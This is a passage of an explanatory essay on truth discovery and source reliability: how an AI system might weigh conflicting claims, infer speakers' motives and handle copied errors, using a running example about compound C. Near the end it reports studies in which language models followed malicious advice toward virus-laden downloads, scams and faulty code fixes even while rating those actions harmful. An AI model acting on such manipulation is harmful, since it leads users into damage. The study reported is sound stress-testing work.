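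According to Chalmers, most theories of what an internal state represents rely on information (what causes the state or correlates with it), use (how the state affects later processing and behaviour), or both. Researchers can measure information with a probe, and test use by editing the state and watching the output. Chalmers reports that most philosophers think neither information nor use is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

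An experiment Chalmers describes shows why it is risky to label one state in isolation. Researchers edited a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit had changed something like a belief. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Whether the model believed that the tower was in Rome depends on which of these responses an interpreter gives more weight.

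Putnam argued in 1975 that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. Suppose two countries sell different chemicals under the name "compound C" but publish identical reports about them. Two networks trained identically on those reports would have the same internal state, but a question about C would concern a different chemical in each country. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could often use a description that depends only on the system's internal state, which here might be "the compound that these reports call C".

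AI researchers have an important advantage over Quine's linguist because they can inspect nearly every computational fact about a network, rerun it under different conditions and change it. Chalmers also points out that language models already use human languages and arguably inherit the meanings of their words, so researchers don't have to work out those meanings from scratch. He finds it unclear whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, but he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language.

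## Estimating truth and source reliability from conflicting claims

Even if everyone who writes about compound C means the same thing by "lowers blood pressure", their reports still conflict, and a reader has to decide which sources to trust. A reader who knew which drugs worked could measure a source's reliability by checking its past reports, and one who knew how reliable each source was could work out which drugs probably worked. A model that learns from text starts with neither kind of knowledge. Truth discovery is the problem of estimating both together from the claims alone.

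### Clinicians who disagree

Clinicians make mistakes when they compile a patient's record, and often nobody can establish the right answer afterwards. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates without knowing that answer.

In their model, each patient belongs to a true category that nobody observes, such as having or not having high blood pressure. Each clinician has a table of error rates, which gives the probability that the clinician records each category, given the patient's true category. With two categories, two numbers determine the whole table: how often the clinician records high blood pressure in patients who have it, and how often in patients who don't. The earlier example used the same two numbers to describe the laboratory and the manufacturer of C.

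The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that once the truth is fixed, one source's error tells you nothing about another's. The probability of a whole set of reports on a drug is then easy to write down:

P(reports) = P(works) × [product of each source's probability of its report, if the drug works] + P(does not work) × [the same product, if it does not]

Dawid and Skene look for the error rates that make the observed records as probable as possible. They use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which they called "slow but sure". It alternates between two steps until the estimates stop changing. The E-step treats the current error rates as correct and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each possible answer is true. The M-step treats those probabilities as correct and recalculates each source's error rates, counting each report as a fraction of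 a correct one equal to its probability of being right.

### One round by hand

Suppose a laboratory, a hospital and a magazine have each stated whether each of 200 drugs lowers blood pressure. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that half of the drugs work and that each source is as accurate about the drugs that work as about those that don't. These figures are invented, and the calculations that follow are only illustrations.

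| Source that disagrees with the other two | Number of drugs | Probability that the majority is right, after one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Magazine | 39 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hospital | 31 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Laboratory | 21 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

To start the algorithm, we assume that the majority is always right. The M-step then counts how often each source agrees with the majority. The laboratory does so for 179 of the 200 drugs, which gives it an accuracy of 0.895. The hospital's accuracy is 0.845 and the magazine's is 0.805.

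Compound C is one of the 21 drugs on which the laboratory disagrees with both other sources. The laboratory reports that C does not work, and the other two report that it does. In the E-step, the probability of these reports if C works is 0.105 × 0.845 × 0.805, or 0.0714. If C does not work, the probability is 0.895 × 0.155 × 0.195, or 0.0271. The posterior probability that C works is 0.0714 ÷ (0.0714 + 0.0271), or about 0.73.

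In the next round, the laboratory gets partial credit for its report on C instead of none. The three accuracies become 0.884, 0.818 and 0.768, and the probability that C works falls to 0.66. After many more rounds, the accuracies settle at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75 and the probability at 0.57, so the hospital and the magazine still narrowly outvote the laboratory.

The laboratory gains influence without anyone checking the drugs, because it agrees with each of the other sources more often than those sources agree with each other.

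### What the claims can settle

Other answers might fit the claims as well as the one the algorithm found. An unknown is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. With three sources, we can check this with a short calculation.

Each "works" counts as +1 and each "does not work" as −1, for both the reports and the truth. Let s be the average product of a source's report and the truth. A source with accuracy a has s = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, so perfect accuracy gives 1, guessing gives 0, and always being wrong gives −1. The truth is hidden, so we can't calculate s directly. But we can calculate the average product of two sources' reports from their claims, and if the sources err independently, it equals the product of their s values.

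The laboratory and the hospital agree on 148 drugs and disagree on 52, so their average product is (148 − 52) ÷ 200 = 0.48. For the laboratory and the magazine it is 0.40, and for the hospital and the magazine it is 0.30. Multiplying the two averages that involve the laboratory, and dividing by the one that doesn't, leaves only the laboratory's value:

s² = 0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 0.64

If s is 0.8 for the laboratory, it must be 0.6 for the hospital and 0.5 for the magazine. The accuracies are then 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, the same values the algorithm reached.

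But 0.64 is also the square of −0.8. In that case the hospital's value is −0.6 and the magazine's is −0.5, and the accuracies are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. All three sources are usually wrong, and every drug that seemed to work does not work. This solution predicts exactly the same pattern of claims as the other one, so adding more drugs or more sources of the same kind would not help to choose between them. The algorithm would have reached this solution if it had started by assuming that the majority is always wrong.

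This method needs at least three sources. With only the laboratory and the hospital, the average of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 or from accuracies of 1.00 and 0.74. Three sources are also just enough when each source's error rate differs between drugs that work and drugs that don't. The unknowns are then six error rates and the share of drugs that work. The eight possible patterns of reports have seven independent frequencies, which are generally enough to determine the seven unknowns, apart from the flip.

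The claims alone can't rule out the flipped solution, so most methods assume that sources are right more often than not. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to yes-or-no verdicts from language models and chooses the solution that agrees with the majority of votes. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), a method for combining language models' ratings, constrains each model's ratings not to fall as quality rises. These rules are sensible for a panel of competent judges, but less safe for compound C if most of the text about it comes from people selling it.

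A measurement distinguishes the two solutions better. Suppose someone tests a drug that all three sources praise and finds that it works. This result has a probability of 0.991 under the ordinary solution and 0.009 under the flipped one, so a single test favours the ordinary solution by 108 to 1. This is encouraging for LawZero's design, which would train on factual observations as well as communication acts. A few measurements could, in principle, settle how to interpret reports about thousands of unmeasured drugs. But the sources would have to be about as reliable on those drugs as on the measured ones, and a manufacturer might report carefully only on drugs that it expects regulators to retest.

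### Omissions and false claims

Sources also mislead by leaving things out. Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, give the example of a Harry Potter film. IMDb lists three of its actors, while Netflix lists only Daniel Radcliffe. An invented site, BadSource.com, lists Radcliffe and Emma Watson but adds Johnny Depp, who was not in the film. If an omission counts as a denial, Netflix and BadSource.com are equally accurate, each right about two of the four names. But all of Netflix's errors are omissions, so a name it lists deserves more trust than one that only BadSource.com lists.

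The Latent Truth Model gives each source two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the source states, and specificity is the share of false claims that it doesn't state. A site that lists part of a film's cast counts as denying the names it omits, while a site that doesn't cover the film counts as making no claim. The same approach would suit a reference book that lists treatments for high blood pressure but omits a particular treatment.

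To fit the model, Zhao and colleagues first assign each fact a truth value at random. They then redraw every value in repeated rounds, using each source's record on all the other facts to set the odds. They estimate the probability that a fact is true as the share of later rounds in which it comes out true.

They tested the model on lists of authors from 879 online booksellers and lists of directors from 12 film sites, and checked 100 books and 100 films by hand. The model correctly judged 99.5% of the claimed authors and 89.2% of the claimed directors, compared with 88.0% and 82.1% for majority voting. A version that ignored omissions accepted every claim as true. On the books, part of the advantage over voting came from the cutoff for accepting a name. Many sellers list only the first author, so co-authors rarely get half the votes. Voting with a cutoff of about 20% would have done as well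 as the model, but nobody could have known to choose that cutoff without checked answers.

Zhao and colleagues also faced the flipped solution. They gave the model a strong prior that sources rarely state falsehoods, with an expected specificity of about 0.99, because otherwise it "could flip every truth" and still fit the claims well. Even with this prior, the model did little better than guessing in simulations where sources stated about 70% of the false facts. They acknowledge that malicious sources would cause trouble, and suggest running the model several times and removing the worst sources after each run.

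### Misreading the page

The Latent Truth Model assumes that what each source claimed is already known. LawZero's contextualizing program would have to work that out from web pages. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google faced the same difficulty on a very large scale in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), when they tried to score websites by the accuracy of the facts they state. They used 16 programs that turn sentences into simple facts, such as that Barack Obama's nationality is American. These programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong.

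In the paper's main example, four pages state that Obama is American, two state that he is Kenyan, and two don't mention his nationality. Five programs of uneven quality extract 26 claims from the eight pages: 12 that he is American, 12 that he is Kenyan, and two that he is North American. A method that treats every combination of page and program as a separate source would produce a tie between American and Kenyan.

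Dong and colleagues add a hidden variable for whether a page really makes the claim. Their model gives more weight to extraction programs that agree with one another about what pages state, and it treats most of the extra Kenyan extractions as misreadings. That leaves four pages that say Obama is American and two that say he is Kenyan. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, the probability that he is American is 0.995.

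That confidence is surprisingly high for such mediocre sources, but two pages that are wrong independently are unlikely to pick the same wrong country out of ten, so their agreement is strong evidence. Whether C lowers blood pressure is a yes-or-no question with only one wrong answer, so any pages that are wrong about it will agree. Four pages against two, at the same accuracy, would raise a probability of 0.5 only to 0.69.

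Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion facts extracted from more than two billion pages, and scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They measured error as the average squared gap between a fact's estimated probability and the right answer (1 if true, 0 if false). When every source started with the same accuracy, separating misreadings from false claims reduced this error from 0.131 to 0.105. Taking the starting accuracies from Freebase, a public database of facts, reduced it to 0.054. But Freebase also supplied many of the right answers, and a fact counted as false if Freebase gave a different value, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement with Freebase rather than greater accuracy.

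The researchers also manually checked 100 randomly chosen websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the other 15 had stated only trivial facts, such as that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi, and none failed because of false facts. The scores had little to do with popularity. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites ranked highly on PageRank, Google's measure based on links between pages. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

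### Short track records and hard questions

Estimating a source's reliability requires a track record, and most web sources have a very short one. In the Google data, 74% of pages supplied fewer than five facts. Dong and colleagues pooled small sources, first combining a site's pages on one kind of fact, such as dates of birth, and then the whole site if necessary. This reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.090 when the method started with no outside information. When the starting values came from Freebase, pooling raised the error slightly, from 0.054 to 0.059, because those values were already good enough to judge small sources separately. Pooling also hides real differences, since a drug company's trial reports might be reliable even if its advertisements are not.

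Detailed error tables make the shortage of data worse. On a five-point rating scale, Dawid and Skene's model needs a table of 25 probabilities for each source. Ahn used it to combine five language models' ratings of news summaries. With 1,600 summaries, the combined ratings had a correlation of 0.555 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.521 for a simple average. With only 50 summaries, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's own method uses five numbers per model instead of 25, and its correlation fell only from 0.556 with 1,600 summaries to 0.550 with 50.

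Differences in difficulty can cause more serious mistakes. Suppose each source has reported on 100 drugs. Ninety are well understood, and the source is right about them 99% of the time. The other ten, including C, are so poorly understood that its reports are no better than coin tosses. Its overall accuracy is 94.1%, so a model with one accuracy per source would give its report on C a likelihood ratio of about 16. If three such sources agreed about C, the combined ratio would be about 4,000, although the correct ratio is 1 because their reports carry no information about C.

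Several methods try to correct for this. One, which Zhao and colleagues compared with their own, gives sources less credit for getting easy facts right. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's model with three properties of each item: how difficult it is, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easily a rater could guess the answer. But the model then has more to estimate about each claim. If only four sources have mentioned C, their reports contain very little information about how hard the question was.

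### Language models as sources and judges

Developers can also ask several language models the same question and treat the answers as conflicting claims. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's model for combining labels, with each language model or prompt version treated as a separate rater.

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found that inferring reliability from agreement can go badly wrong. The test used 13 AI agents, built from five language models with different prompts and tools, and 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Majority voting chose the right answer 62.4% of the time, while Dawid and Skene's method did so 50.0% of the time. Six of the agents were versions of the same weak model, and each got fewer than half of the questions right. They tended to make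 the same mistakes, and the method treated their agreement as a sign of reliability. Its answers matched the six agents' most common answer on 98.8% of the questions.

The problem was the assumption of conditional independence. On simulated agents that erred independently, the same program scored 99.2%, against 97.8% for voting. Berti-Equille's own method counts agents built from the same model as about one vote, and it scored 71.6% on the real agents. On a larger set of 10,000 questions, it scored 70.7%, against 67.4% for voting.

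A few checked answers helped more than any of these methods. Using 20 questions with known answers to pick the best single agent gave an accuracy of 80.5%. But when Berti-Equille instead fixed the right answers to up to 20% of the questions inside the new method, its accuracy on the remaining MMLU questions changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Each checked answer added only one observation to an agent's record, and the method still judged agents by one another on all the other questions. A few blood pressure measurements might have just as little effect on a model that held thousands of reports and was wrong about how their errors were related.

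A language model can also judge which claims are true. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the conflicting values that websites gave for a book, film or flight, and asked it for the correct ones. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values that are returned.

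| Data | Latent Truth Model | GPT-4o-mini, best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 0.696 | 0.782 |
| Film directors | 0.796 | 0.817 |
| Flight times and gates | 0.821 | 0.912 |

To test whether the model had remembered the answers from its training, Kucuk and colleagues replaced the flight numbers with meaningless codes. The best score fell only to 0.905, which suggests the model was mostly weighing the values it was given. But the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording and the model. On the books, prompts that used general terms such as "entity" in place of "book" scored between 0.38 and 0.53. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-4o-mini on the books but scored only 0.336 on the flights, where it returned few of the right values.

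The Latent Truth Model's score on books also calls for some caution, because Zhao and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.997 on data from the same bookselling website after cleaning the lists and separating the authors' names. That kind of preparation probably explains much of the difference, and it matters as much for a contextualizing program as the statistics do.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) applies source reliability to retrieval, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Its system estimates how reliable each source is and weights that source's answers accordingly, so it can choose a correct answer even if most of the sources give a wrong one. From the first to the last of seven tests in one series, the system's score fell from 0.738 to 0.552, while the score for ordinary retrieval fell from 0.560 to 0.168.

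*ConflictScore* (2026) reports a simpler approach that only detects whether the retrieved documents conflict. On the 2025 version of TruthfulQA, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.85% of questions correctly when it used ten retrieved documents. Instructions to pay attention to the evidence raised this to 86.78%. When the researchers told the model where its first answer had overlooked a conflict and asked it to try again, it reached 88.96%. For compound C, such a warning could stop a model from repeating the press release too confidently, but the model would still have to decide whether to believe the laboratory or the manufacturer.

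## Reading a speaker's motives from what is said

An error rate measures how often a source is wrong but doesn't explain why, and the reason helps predict where else the source will be wrong. A laboratory with a faulty blood pressure monitor could misreport the effects of any drug, while a manufacturer might be accurate about every drug except the ones it sells. To allow for this bias, a model has to infer what the manufacturer wants to achieve by speaking. Bengio and colleagues classify people's intentions as unobservable, so the Scientist AI could at most estimate their probability.

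### When a claim counts against its source

A surprising report can change a listener's mind about both the claim and the person making it. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two Bayesian models of this process. In the simpler one, from a 2003 book by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable witness is always right and an unreliable one answers without regard to the truth.

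Let h be the prior probability that the claim is true, r the prior probability that the witness is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable witness would make this claim. Once the witness has made it:

P(witness is reliable) = hr ÷ [hr + a(1 − r)]

P(claim is true) = h[r + a(1 − r)] ÷ [hr + a(1 − r)]

A reliable witness makes the claim only if it is true, which has probability h. An unreliable witness makes it with probability a. Hearing the claim lowers trust in the witness whenever h is less than a, because an unreliable witness is then more likely than a reliable one to make it.

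Suppose a stranger reports that C lowers blood pressure, and r and a are both 0.5. If the claim has a prior probability of 0.3, the report raises it to 0.56, while trust in the stranger falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the stranger instead reports that a single dose of C cures high blood pressure for life, a claim with a prior of 0.01, its probability rises only to 0.03 and trust falls to 0.02.

Several witnesses can reverse this. In *Testimony*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) discuss claims that seem too odd not to be true, where agreement between independent witnesses justifies more confidence in an implausible report than in a plausible one. Suppose C has exactly one of 1,000 equally likely side effects, and a witness who is making it up picks one at random. If one witness names blue fingernails, the probability that this is the side effect is about 0.50. If a second independent witness also names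 them, the probability rises to 0.999, compared with 0.90 when two witnesses agree on a yes-or-no claim with even prior odds. As with the web pages on Obama's nationality, independent errors rarely coincide when there are many wrong answers.

The basic model cannot represent a liar, because its unreliable witnesses answer at random. The other model Merdes and colleagues examine, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, covers every degree of reliability from always right to always wrong. If the listener thinks a source is wrong more often than right, its praise of C counts as evidence against C.

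This can go wrong when the listener has little information. Suppose the listener starts with a probability of 0.3 that C works and considers all degrees of reliability equally likely. The first favourable report leaves that probability at 0.3 but lowers the source's expected reliability from 0.50 to 0.43. When the source repeats the report, the probability falls to 0.25. It falls because Olsson's model uses a shortcut, updating on each report separately. If the listener considered both reports together, the probability would stay at 0.3. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the basic problem of learning whom to trust from testimony alone.

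### Telling promotion from candour

A source's record on other subjects can reveal a motive that no single claim would. Suppose a firm is equally likely to be candid or promotional. If it is candid, it reports as accurately as the university laboratory in the earlier example, so it praises a product with probability 0.34. If it is promotional, it praises every product. The firm publishes positive claims about several products, most recently C. These figures are invented for illustration.

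| Positive claims so far | Probability that the firm is promotional | Probability that C works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.746 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.962 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.30 |

A candid firm would praise five products in a row with probability 0.34<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.0045, while a promotional firm would always do so. The probability that the firm is promotional is then 1 ÷ 1.0045, or more than 99%, so its praise of C barely changes the probability from the prior of 0.30. The record also lowers the probability for the first product it praised, from 0.43 at the time to 0.30.

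The conclusion depends on what a candid firm would do. If it dropped every product that failed its own tests, it would also praise everything it sold. Five positive claims would then leave the odds even, and the probability that C works would be about 0.55.

The inference also depends on assuming that a promotional firm always praises products. Under that assumption, one critical report proves that the firm is candid and restores the credibility of its praise for other products to 0.79. A dishonest firm could exploit this by criticising something it hardly sells. A safer assumption is that a promotional firm praises each product with probability 0.95. Five positive reports and one critical one then still leave a 93% chance that the firm is promotional.

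### What a helpful speaker would have said

Listeners also learn from what a speaker chose not to say. If a researcher says that some patients improved on C, most people conclude that others did not, because a researcher who knew that all of them had improved would have said so. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed this kind of reasoning mathematically in 2012, in what became the Rational Speech Acts model. It has three steps:

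Literal listener: L<sub>0</sub>(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S(u | w) ∝ exp(α[log L<sub>0</sub>(w | u) − cost(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L<sub>1</sub>(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w)

Here w is a possible state of the world and u is something the speaker could say. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The literal listener rules out only the states in which the words are false. The speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the truth without too much effort, and α sets how strong that preference is. The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice of words.

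Suppose either all the patients improved or only some did, with equal probability, and the researcher can say "some" or "all". With α at 1 and no penalty for either word, a researcher who saw only some improve always says "some". One who saw all of them improve says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. After hearing "some", the literal listener still considers both cases equally likely, while the pragmatic listener assigns a probability of 0.75 to only some patients having improved.

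This reasoning assumes that the researcher wants to inform people. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A listener who suspects the motive can still infer that probably only a minority improved, because an investigator who wanted the treatment to look good would have said "most patients improved" if that had been true.

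### Speakers with something to gain

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, developed a Bayesian listener who allows for the speaker's self-interest. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) gives the later version, in which the speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

R(a) = λR<sub>L</sub>(a) + (1 − λ)R<sub>S</sub>(a)

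R<sub>L</sub> is what the listener gains from taking action a, R<sub>S</sub> is what the speaker gains from it, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker tends to say whatever would lead a trusting listener to the action with the highest mixed reward:

P(u) ∝ exp(β Σ<sub>a</sub> R(a) × P(trusting listener takes a, given u))

A speaker with a larger β chooses the best option more consistently. The vigilant listener infers R<sub>L</sub> from the recommendation, using prior beliefs about the speaker's benevolence and incentives.

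Take a doctor who recommends C over an older drug. One of the two drugs is better for the patient, with even odds, and choosing it is worth 1 to the patient, against 0 for the other. The doctor may also earn a commission on C, worth 1 to the doctor. With β at 4 and a patient who would follow any advice, the equations give these probabilities that C is the better drug:

| Doctor's benevolence | No commission | Commission on C |
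|---|---|---|
| High (λ = 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Low (λ = 0.2) | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The commission does little damage to the benevolent doctor's advice, but makes the selfish doctor's almost worthless.

People seem to reason in much the same way. In the first of two experiments in *Rational vigilance*, 626 American adults judged recommendations from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend and a romantic partner, each with four possible rewards for giving the advice (from nothing to $1,000 in the credit card scenario). Across these 16 combinations, people's average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99 in the three scenarios. However, the researchers fitted three of the model's parameters to the same ratings, which made a close match easier. The second experiment, with 555 people, is more persuasive because it tested a less obvious prediction. A larger incentive increased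 trust when the speaker and listener shared the payoff, which would not happen if people simply distrusted anyone with an incentive.

### The limits of cheap talk

There is also a limit to how much a listener can learn, however well they understand the speaker's motives. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel established this limit in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) for "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and impossible to verify.

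In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener hears a message and chooses an action, also a number, aiming to match the true one as closely as possible. The speaker wants the action to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount b. For instance, the number could be how effective C is, the action how widely doctors prescribe it, and the speaker a manufacturer that always wants it prescribed a little more widely than its effectiveness justifies.

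If the manufacturer reported the exact number and doctors believed it, the manufacturer would do better to exaggerate. Doctors know this, so exact reports can't be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy, the messages reveal only which of a limited number of ranges the truth lies in. The number of ranges, N, must satisfy:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

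When b is 0.1, there are at most two ranges, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. Doctors respond to a "low" message with 0.15 and to a "high" one with 0.65. A manufacturer that knows the true value is 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range is left and the messages carry no information.

Better inference about motives would not help doctors here, because they already know exactly what the manufacturer wants. They would need a check on false claims, such as published trial data or fines. This limit applies to firms that expect doctors to be skeptical. Old press releases written for trusting readers may reveal more, but firms could change how they write once they know that AI systems discount their claims.

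### Whether language models allow for motives

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a noisy image contained. They could then revise their estimate after seeing another player's number, which was either deliberate advice or an answer they had secretly observed. Like people, both models moved less towards advice than towards an observed answer. When asked to reason step by step first, they moved further towards both, going more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases, compared with 34% to 37% for people.

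The second experiment used the stranger, neighbour, friend and partner scenarios. Wu and colleagues asked each model how trustworthy each speaker was, how valuable each incentive was, and how good the recommended product was. They then used the vigilance equations to predict the third set of ratings from the first two. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was lower for three models trained to reason at length, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1 was advising a user instead of deciding for itself, the correlation was slightly negative.

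The third experiment replaced these short scenarios with 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell below 0.2 for all three models tested. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was still only 0.31. The models also did worse on longer segments, which suggests that other details made them give less weight to the motive.

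These correlations measure whether a model's judgment of a product is consistent with its judgment of the speaker. They don't show whether either judgment is correct, and nobody established how good the advertised products were. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks with right answers. The models had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, pick the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose which of four code changes would fix a security flaw. GPT-5, which had the correct answer, gave them either helpful or malicious advice.

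Without advice, each model solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this by an average of 20 percentage points, and malicious advice reduced it by 41. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on website tasks but only 10 on code tasks. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only 24 tasks, four of them on websites, but malicious advice reduced every model's average.

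Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the advised actions on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models could often tell that an action was bad when asked directly, yet they took it anyway. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made the models too trusting.

They also built a program that makes the models use these ratings. It asks the model to make its own choice without seeing the advice, and separately to rate the advised action. It then updates an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, which starts at 0.5, and follows the advice only if that estimate exceeds the model's estimated ability at the task. The program recovered 36 of the points lost to malicious advice, while a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.

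The program also reduced performance by 17 points when the advice was helpful, which its settings explain. For a model with an ability of 0.7, a first piece of advice rated 0.54 raises the adviser's usefulness only to about 0.57, so the model does not use it. The rating would have to be about 0.9 for the model to use the advice. This caution is sensible if malicious advisers are common, but it sacrifices too much performance if they are rare.

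A model may also start with too generous a view of people. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares motive ratings from human participants with those from Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, and its title gives the main result. Such a bias would matter most for sources with short records. If a model started with a 0.05 probability that the firm praising C was promotional, one positive claim would raise it to only 0.13, but five would raise it to 0.92.

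### Inferring beliefs and goals together

A speaker's motive is easier to infer together with the speaker's beliefs, although neither is directly visible. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of inference. It uses a language model to suggest beliefs and goals for a character in a story, and to estimate how likely the character's actions would be under each combination. It then calculates the posterior with Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable or includes earlier parts of the story. This process resembles LawZero's division of work between the Explainer and the Predictor.

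In one example, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The system first uses only the state of the roses and what she might have seen, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes they are fresh. It then adds her actions and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, which help show that she believes this.

Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. The gain was largest on a test with long descriptions of people's behaviour, where accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.5%. This is good evidence that explicit Bayesian inference can improve on a language model's first answer. But the system stops searching once it assigns an answer high confidence, whether or not that answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues report two kinds of error that a skilled liar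 would try to cause: the system sometimes overlooks a relevant mental state, and it sometimes misjudges the likelihoods when several explanations are similar.

### A liar who sounds candid

We can't tell from a firm's statements whether it is honest if a dishonest firm would say just what a candid one would. Suppose a candid firm would praise 34% of its products, and a dishonest firm praises the same share, chosen at random. Their reports look the same, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1 and a longer record would not help.

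Checking its reports against measurements can expose this firm. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) includes calibration among its strategies for dealing with such instruments, and the same idea works for people. A candid firm's report matches the facts 90% of the time, and the random firm's 56%. If ten reports are all right, that favours candour by about 107 to 1.

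A firm that is candid about everything except C would pass all ten checks. If 10% of otherwise candid firms would lie to protect their most profitable drug, no number of accurate reports on other drugs would change that figure. When an otherwise candid firm praises C, the probability that C works is about 0.67, compared with 0.79 for a fully candid firm. The model's estimate could be more accurate with data on how much of the firm's income depends on C, but a firm that pays a ghostwriter and keeps its name off the article hides that evidence too.

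## Shared errors and coordinated falsehoods

Readers who don't know that the manufacturer of compound C paid for a ghostwritten article will count the company's claim twice, once for the press release and once for the article. Sources can also share an error because they copied one another or learned from the same textbook, and a campaign can plant the same falsehood in many places. In each case, the assumption of conditional independence fails because one source's mistake makes another's more likely.

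### One report in four places

Suppose the university laboratory reports that C works, and three newspapers repeat this without checking it. They would have printed the story whether or not C worked, so once a reader has seen the laboratory's report, each newspaper's version has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability that C works remains 0.79.

A model that mistakenly counted the newspapers as three more laboratories would multiply four likelihood ratios of 9, raising the odds that C works to about 2,800 to 1, a probability of 0.9996. By that estimate, the model would be wrong about one such drug in 2,800, but it would actually be wrong about one in five. The figures in this calculation and in later ones about C or similar drugs are invented for illustration.

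If the newspapers credit the laboratory, LawZero's contextualized records could show where the claim came from. But many websites copy without saying so. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) describes false stories that spread across the web, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

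### Sources that repeat a common opinion

Shared errors can be impossible to detect from the reports alone. In the earlier truth discovery example, a laboratory, a hospital and a magazine reported on 200 drugs, half of which worked. Assuming the sources erred independently, their pattern of agreement implied accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75.

Suppose instead that none of the three sources has observed the drugs. Each one repeats the prevailing medical opinion, which is correct for 80% of drugs, and sometimes misreports it. The laboratory's reports match the opinion 90% of the time, the hospital's 80% and the magazine's 75%. The sources will agree and disagree exactly as often as before, because the opinion replaces the truth in every step of the arithmetic. Dawid and Skene's method would return the same estimates, but these would measure how well each source reports the opinion.

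| | Sources observe the truth | Sources repeat the opinion |
|---|---|---|
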